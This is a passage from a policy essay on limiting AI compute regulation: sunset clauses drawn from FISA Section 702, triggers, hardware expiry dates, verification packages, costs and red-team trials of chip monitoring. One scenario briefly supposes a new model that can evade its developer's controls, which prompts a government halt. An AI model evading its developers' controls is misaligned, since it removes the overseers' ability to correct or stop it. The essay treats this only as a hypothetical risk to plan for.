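The true number of searches may be higher. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that in March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts access Americans' messages without the required approval and records. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, critics argue that these searches escaped the official count. The law required the government to release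 the ruling or a summary by 13 September. By late October it had released neither, but it kept asking Congress for a renewal.

In April 2026 Congress passed two short extensions of Section 702, the second for 45 days. The House rejected another on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day. But collection continued, because in March the surveillance court had approved it for another year, until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* cites testimony by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in the number of communications collected.

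These two surveillance laws show that sunset dates can force changes and sometimes end a power, and that a government can keep using a power for months or years after the law behind it expires. They cannot show how often such powers grow, because they became famous for their abuses.

### What should need a vote

A compute law should expire by default, so that those who want to keep it must win a vote. Requiring a supermajority would stop a bare majority from renewing the law because it is a useful political weapon, but it would also make accidental lapses more likely. In April 2026 the House approved a three-year renewal of section 702 by 235 votes to 191, or 55%. A 60% rule would have blocked that renewal but allowed the 45-day stopgap extension, which got 70%.

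A better arrangement is to require a simple majority to renew existing powers and a supermajority to add new ones. In the example with 100 legislators, requiring 75 votes for new powers would keep licences out but let location checks continue. In the United States, an ordinary law cannot bind a later Congress, which could repeal the supermajority rule by simple majority. As part of a statute, the rule would therefore mainly force legislators to admit that they were removing a safeguard. It would be harder to remove from a constitution or a treaty.

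Each new power also needs its own vote. The statute could list location checks, compute accounts, workload verification and off switches separately, and state that permission for one does not extend to the others. Otherwise, leaders can put an unpopular power into a bill too important for members to reject. Reform groups object to adding section 702 to the annual defence bill because members would have to choose between funding defence policy and voting for a warrant requirement. Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act is in the same bill, together with two other measures aimed at China's chip supply.

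One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more say over export controls. The Standard notes that later presidents might struggle to relax the limits on sales to China as a result. Whatever the bill's merits as trade policy, a regime meant to stay limited needs rules that are harder to tighten than to loosen.

Bargaining over unrelated issues can also defeat a renewal. The House attached a ban on a central bank digital currency to its section 702 bill, and the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. A compute law could guarantee a vote on renewal alone, with no unrelated amendments, at least 60 days before the end date.

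### Triggers and the people who measure them

A published trigger is a rule, set in advance, about which evidence would justify a stronger or weaker regime. For instance, the legislature could be required to vote within 30 days on workload checks for an owner if inspectors find that the owner cannot account for 7,900 H100s, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a year. If the danger were too urgent to wait for a vote, a court might authorise the checks for 60 days, after which they would end unless the legislature had approved them. A trigger that forces a vote is safer than one that grants the power automatically, because a false alarm then leads to a debate instead of a new form of surveillance.

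Conditions for loosening oversight are harder to write. If the regulator finds no undeclared training runs for three years, developers may be obeying the rule, nobody may have wanted to break it, or the checks may have missed something. Reviewers could test the checks by hiding a large, harmless run with the operator's help and seeing whether the regulator finds it. If the regulator passes such tests and finds no violations for several years, it should have to inspect less often or explain why it cannot.

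The timing of triggers revives the original dispute. By Ansari's figures, new on-chip mechanisms would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, so if work began only when a trigger was met, the controls would arrive far too late. But if manufacturers build the controls into every chip in advance, an official needs only permission, or the willingness to act without it, to switch them on. A reasonable compromise is to fund research and prototypes now, leave dormant controls out of chips, and rely on network equipment that operators can install when a trigger is met. This offers weaker insurance than controls already in the chips, but it gives a later government less to misuse.

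Someone independent of the regulator must judge whether the evidence meets a trigger, because the regulator would gain powers if it does. That reviewer needs access to inspection records, funding the regulator does not control, and a deadline for publishing. Section 702 shows that a deadline alone is weak. The statute could say that if the review is not published before the renewal vote, the legislature may renew the powers for only 90 days. A complete ban on renewal would be stricter, but it would let an official who wanted to end the regime do so by withholding the report.

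### Making the hardware expire with the law

Suppose Congress requires an off switch in every AI chip sold from the end of 2027, and the law expires at the end of 2030. The chips sold in those three years would still contain the switch, and its key would still work. To use it, a later government would need only a new law, or an old exception that its lawyers could interpret broadly.

If chips stop working unless the regulator renews their licences each week, every covered data centre would shut down within days of the law expiring, because nobody would be authorised to issue new ones. Legislators would then be under great pressure to renew the law, however badly the regulator had behaved.

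Manufacturers could give each chip a release date, after which it would never again need a licence to run. A court would hold the only signing key that could postpone the date, and would use it only if the legislature had renewed the law. Until the release date, an owner who disconnected a chip from the network would still lose the use of it when its weekly licence ran out.

Storing stolen chips until the release date would often be a poor investment for a smuggler. If that date is three years away and prices keep falling at the 30% a year Alexander estimates, new chips with the same computing power will cost only about a third as much by then. A state that could not buy new chips might still store stolen ones.

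The hardest part would be a clock that the owner cannot move forward and the government cannot hold back. A battery-powered clock inside a sealed enclosure might work, but it would have to survive years of storage and attack. Ordinary firmware updates must also be unable to change the release mechanism, or the regulator could delete it.

A more permanent method is a fuse that disconnects the control circuit forever when it burns. The owner could be confident that nobody would reactivate the circuit, but the public would lose the option of using it if AI became dangerous later. Equipment outside the chip is easier to remove. The owner can unplug a network limiter when the law expires, and anyone can see that it is gone. The register and compute accounts also need an end date, with an outside auditor to supervise deletion, because a copied list of chips would remain useful long after inspections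 ended.

### The risk of ending too soon

An expiry date may fall at a bad time. *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (Kim, 2026) reported that in April 2026 officials were preparing for gaps in intelligence during a delicate ceasefire with Iran because section 702 was about to lapse. The law eventually lapsed for reasons that had little to do with its usefulness. Democrats refused to extend it while they objected to the acting intelligence director, and President Trump later tied renewal to an elections bill.

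By 4 December, section 702 had been out of force for 175 days. If a chip regime lapsed completely for that long, a developer with 29,000 H100s could finish a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP with more than two months to spare.

More frequent renewals make a lapse more likely. Suppose each renewal has a 90% chance of passing on time, independently of the others. A law that expires every year needs nine renewals to cover ten years, so it has a 39% chance of lasting that long without a lapse. With three-year terms the chance is 73%, and with five-year terms it is 90%. But a five-year term gives an abusive government longer before it must defend its record. Three years seems reasonable for registers and location checks, and one year for any power to read workloads or stop chips.

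A wind-down period would reduce the disruption from an accidental lapse. Existing checks could continue for six months after the end date, but officials could not add new ones or use the data for anything else. However, a wind-down also removes the pressure on lawmakers to act. A month after section 702 lapsed, with collection still running, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that lawmakers seemed in no hurry to settle its future. The wind-down should therefore happen only once, and a temporary extension should not restart it.

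Some designers might prefer to drop fixed dates and let the evidence decide when the powers end.

| | Fixed date | Date tied to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| When the powers end | On a day that everyone knows in advance | When a reviewer finds that a stated condition holds |
| Who must act | Those who want to keep the powers | Those who want to end them |
| How someone could abuse it | Block the renewal to win something unrelated | Keep finding reasons why the condition does not yet hold |
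| Worst error | The regime lapses as danger grows | The regime outlasts the danger |

In principle, evidence is a better basis than a fixed date for deciding when controls should end, since nobody knows today whether AI will be more dangerous in 2029 or 2032. But a condition such as "until advanced AI is safe" could keep the controls in place forever, and researchers do not agree on how to test it. The best combination is probably a fixed date as the outer limit, with an earlier vote on renewal if the evidence justifies it. A court could allow one 90-day extension to cover a crisis in the final weeks.

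People who consider an AI catastrophe likely will find end dates too lenient, because a legislature can correct unnecessary rules later but may not get the chance to restore rules it wrongly let lapse. Their argument is strongest for the register and the basic checks, which reveal little and take years to rebuild. It is weaker for off switches and access to workloads, because a government that abuses these powers may also stop anyone from correcting the abuse.

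## Testing whether a limited regime still works as insurance

Some safeguards take away things a regulator would need in an emergency. For example, a regulator that holds only a count of each country's chips has to ask the owners where the chips are before it can send anyone to unplug them. Four questions help show whether a design keeps enough insurance value to justify its intrusions.

1. What would it detect or stop? A useful answer gives the size of the training run, the chance of catching it and the time this would take.
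2. How soon could anyone use it? This includes the years needed to develop and install equipment as well as the time needed to pass a law.
3. What does it reveal in ordinary years, when nobody is breaking the rule?
4. What could the worst plausible holder do with it? This means the worst government or company likely to control the system during its lifetime, who may not be the one that sets it up.

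### Five packages compared

The table applies the test to five packages of measures. T marks a judgement based on an experiment or a working system, and A marks one based on argument.

| Package | Detects or stops | How soon | Reveals in ordinary years | Worst plausible holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | Large losses of chips from their sites (T for the timing of pings, A against skilled smugglers) | Inspections at once (A), pings in about a year (T) | Who owns chips, how many and roughly where (T) | Chooses targets for an attack, or harasses certain owners (A) |
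| Compute totals | Records that leave many chips unexplained (A) | Now for rented chips (T), later for company-owned ones (A) | How much each large customer computes (T) | Follows a rival's training schedule (A) |
| On-chip attestation | Unapproved software (T), later undeclared training (A) | Now for software (T), five and a half to eight years for training (A) | A signed answer, unless someone changes the firmware (A) | Forces an update that copies users' data (A) |
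| Outside checks by sample | Undeclared training in a known data centre (T for exact replay of inference, A for the rest) | A few years (A) | How busy each rack is, and some conversations if the verifier owns the replay machine (A) | Reads much more than the agreed sample (A) |
| Jointly held off switch | Work on any chip it controls, even where inspectors cannot go (A) | Soon for cables between racks, years for chips (A) | Nothing by itself (A) | Halts a critic's or another country's computing, if the other holders allow it (A) |

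The tests mostly concern where chips are, how much computing customers rent and which software a chip loads. Claims about catching a determined cheat are still supported almost entirely by argument. The last column has no T because nobody can run an experiment on a future government. The nearest evidence is the record of other surveillance powers.

A monitoring method that does well in tests may still fail against someone trying to cheat. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using readings such as power use and network traffic. But those tests were run in cooperative cloud environments, and nobody has systematically tested the software on disguised workloads.

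*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, finds that many international agreements look verifiable without speculative technology, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It projects that governments could check rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which they have not yet done. Friedman points out that, by Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet, and core work on physical inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule.

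### How long new hardware takes to spread

Suppose that from now on every new AI chip has a feature such as workload attestation, and that installed compute multiplies by g each year. If no chips are scrapped, chips with the feature make up 1 − 1/gᵗ of installed compute after t years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, reported on its *AI chips* page in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. The table compares that rate with a slower one.

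| Years since the feature became standard | Share of compute with it, at 2.6 times a year | Share at 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 33% |
| 2 | 85% | 56% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% |
| 4 | 98% | 80% |

Capacity growth may slow. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023. An agreement that limited chip production would also slow the spread of the hardware meant to verify it.

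Older chips could still be a problem when they make up only a small share of the world's compute. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the world's stock in January 2026. If the stock grew 2.6-fold each year, it would reach 39 million H100 equivalents by January 2027. If every chip sold after that had the new feature, the older chips would make up only 2% of compute by 2031. But together they could still do nearly 5,000 year-long training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Many would have broken down or been scrapped by then, but a cheat would need only 7,900 H100 equivalents for one such run.

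Delay makes this worse. If the feature takes 18 months to develop, the stock of chips without it will grow from 39 million H100 equivalents to about 160 million before the first chips with it go on sale.

Retrofits, meaning equipment added to existing data centres, avoid this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of its network taps in a few months with fairly cheap parts. If a retrofit took two years to develop and one year to install, it could cover every declared data centre after three years. By then, chip features that took 18 months to develop would cover 76% of compute, and features that took four years would cover none.

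Forecasts for retrofits can also be too optimistic. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the guarantee processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips, but in April 2026 Ansari still found no working prototype of on-chip metering. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a design that relies on parts already on sale, at least in principle, but the site needs guards and access controls before any of the equipment can be trusted.

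Missing standards could delay either approach. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a speaker from IAPS says that much of the attestation technology more or less exists, but that governments can't require it or make agreements about it until someone specifies exactly what it must do.

### What it would cost

Plan A's team has published the broadest estimate. In a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say the plan's initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. For a site with $1.2 billion of chips, that is $1.2 million to $12 million if the cost of the building is left out. The cost increases that Petrie and Aarne considered acceptable for guarantee processors are roughly 10 to 20 times higher.

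Even $9 billion comes to only $600 for each of the 15 million H100 equivalents of January 2026. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander makes a higher guess, that Plan A's rules might raise the price of AI chips by "a few percent", but he says he doesn't really know.

None of these figures comes from an operator that has installed the equipment and run it for a year. They may also leave out working time lost to measures such as memory wipes, which could cost more than the devices. Still, costs of this size would not prevent governments from adopting a regime they thought necessary, so the stronger objections concern whether the equipment works and who controls it.

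### The Institute for Progress's criteria

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded in August with 23 policy recommendations. In a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They therefore looked for measures that would be worth having either way, and set five criteria:

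1. Target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. Slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and preferably speed it up.
3. Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. Avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage.
5. Avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

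A register of large chip stocks meets most of the five criteria, since it leaves AI services alone and also helps against smuggling. An off switch inside every chip would probably fail the fifth. The fourth criterion covers a problem that the four-question test leaves out. A regime can detect violations well and still put honest companies at a disadvantage, if they declare their training runs and wait for approval while others don't. The criteria don't cover how soon a measure would work, so a policy could meet all five and arrive too late.

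Six of the recommendations concern verification. The Institute proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, lead a consortium with the AI industry to build and deploy verification technology. The consortium would set up shared test hardware, run prize competitions and coordinate a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. Two science agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would fund research, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor compute in foreign countries without those countries' cooperation.

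By the Institute's optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. A single rack of current chips can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. The report's best argument for this spending is that a government without good verification tools would have to use blunter ones in an emergency, such as mass inspections or shutting down data centres. Research on privacy-preserving checks is therefore worth funding even for people who hope nobody will ever use them.

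The recommendation on intelligence agencies is harder to reconcile with the fifth criterion. Spying may be the only way to find secret data centres abroad, but a court or auditor would have trouble seeing what else the agencies collected. The law should at least bar them from spying on domestic companies.

### A minimal regime

A narrow regime built from the better options might work as follows.

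- Developers declare any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP before it starts. Apart from that, only people and companies that own or rent at least 1,600 H100s, or the same computing power in other chips, have any duties, because nobody with fewer could reach the threshold in a year.
- Owners keep the full list of their chips, at home and abroad. The regulator gets commitments to the lists, a count for each country and the serial numbers of chips that fail a location check. Inspectors visit a random sample.
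- Auditors see compute totals and tell the regulator only whether each developer is above or below the threshold.
- Large sites that claim only to serve customers replay a fixed number of jobs on their own machines. This duty begins once the method has survived public trials.
- No chip contains an off switch. A court can order a cloud company to suspend an account, or an operator to unplug the fast cables between racks. The government also keeps a store of network speed limiters for emergencies.
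- The register and the totals expire after three years unless the legislature renews them, and the replay duty after one. The regulator can raise the threshold alone, but only the legislature can lower it or add a power.

One country could start regulating alone. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules.

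### A calm decade

Suppose the regime begins in 2028 and nothing alarming happens for ten years. Most people never notice the regime. If hardware prices fall at Alexander's rate of 30% a year, the price of computing power equal to 1,600 H100s will drop from $64 million to about $1.8 million over that decade. Universities and hospitals would then have duties written for the largest AI companies. The regulator should raise the threshold, since models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would by then be familiar and, in this scenario, harmless. The European Commission has so far failed to raise its own threshold. If the regulator also fails to do so, the regime would cover more organizations without anyone having voted to expand it.

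The regime would also weaken as insurance. Inspectors who never find a violation lose funding and practice, and officials get used to ignoring failed pings. The replay duty, the only part of the regime that checks what chips are doing, needs a new vote every year and would probably lapse at least once in the decade. It could easily be missing when an emergency came.

### A sudden alarm

Suppose that in 2030 tests show a new model can evade its developer's controls, and the government wants to halt all frontier training while it investigates. Cloud companies could suspend their largest customers' accounts within hours. For clusters that AI companies own, the regulator would first have to ask the companies for their lists of locations and check these against the commitments. This would delay the halt by perhaps a day, because the regulator doesn't hold the locations itself.

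The court order could take much longer. A company with 500,000 H100s can do 10²⁶ FLOP in less than six days, so it could complete more than two runs at the threshold during a two-week wait. If a judge on call could rule within a day, the company could do only about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the ruling. A regime with no off switch therefore needs an emergency court, especially as clusters grow.

Once the operator had unplugged the fast cables, crews could fit the stored limiters. At 200 racks a day, they would need about five weeks to cover the company's roughly 6,900 racks. That estimate assumes that each rack holds 72 chips and that the operator cooperates.

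The halt would apply only in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If China holds a tenth of the January 2026 stock, it has 1.5 million H100 equivalents, enough for about 50 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese and openly released models have tended to trail the frontier by about eight months. Kokotajlo argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because much of China's progress builds on American progress. If he is wrong, the United States would have about eight months to reach an agreement or solve the safety problem.

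The regime would be least effective against AI systems that speed up AI research, the Institute for Progress's main concern. AI agents doing research run on inference, and each of their experiments could stay well below 10²⁶ FLOP. The limiters would hamper large experiments, but the agents could keep reasoning and writing code. To stop this, a government would have to control how companies use inference, perhaps by legally capping the share of compute that goes to research. Auditors would then need access to the research logs that the minimal regime does not inspect. A designer who considers automated research the main danger would have to accept a more intrusive regime or rely on other protections.

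### Trials that could prove the design wrong

A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, could test detection by hiding training runs and telling only a referee about them. If the regulator caught 20 out of 20, it could be 95% confident of detecting at least 86% of similar runs. To be equally confident of detecting at least 95%, it would need to catch 59 out of 59. The referee should also count false alarms at honest sites, because a regulator could catch every hidden run by flagging every site.

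Another team should try to abuse the system. The team would receive everything the verifier had collected in a year and try to work out training schedules, customers' identities or the content of their work. If the team succeeded, the regime would have failed on privacy, even if it had caught every hidden run.

Lucid Computing's test system is a good start. Amodo Design reports that the red team has government funding and decides how to run the tests. The Institute for Progress also wants intelligence agencies to attack its proposed data centre. These agencies are probably the most skilled attackers available, but one that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it secret and use it against another country.

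Public audits would test whether the regulator shows restraint in requesting data. Each owner knows how often officials asked it for data, so owners could report their counts to an outside auditor, who would compare the total with the regulator's own figure. A gap would reveal hidden requests, provided that the law forbids gag orders. Auditors should also publish every case in which another agency asked for the data.

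Trials between parties that distrust each other most closely resemble real use. The Institute for Progress proposes a contest in which AI companies or national institutes each run a small cluster, sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else cheated. Each cluster would draw less than a megawatt, enough for about 800 H100s. These would need almost ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the mock limit would have to be nearer 10²³ FLOP. Methods that work at that size might fail in a data centre with thousands of racks.

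Amodo Design cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The Institute recommends using the new dialogue between Washington and Beijing to prepare verification measures, and that preparation could include a similar experiment with AI chips. Each government would attach its own taps to a small cluster in the other's country, try to hide a training run from the other side and try to steal a planted secret. If each side detected the other's hidden run and neither secret was stolen, the two governments would have better evidence than any design paper can provide. If a secret leaked, they would find out before connecting the equipment to anything valuable.
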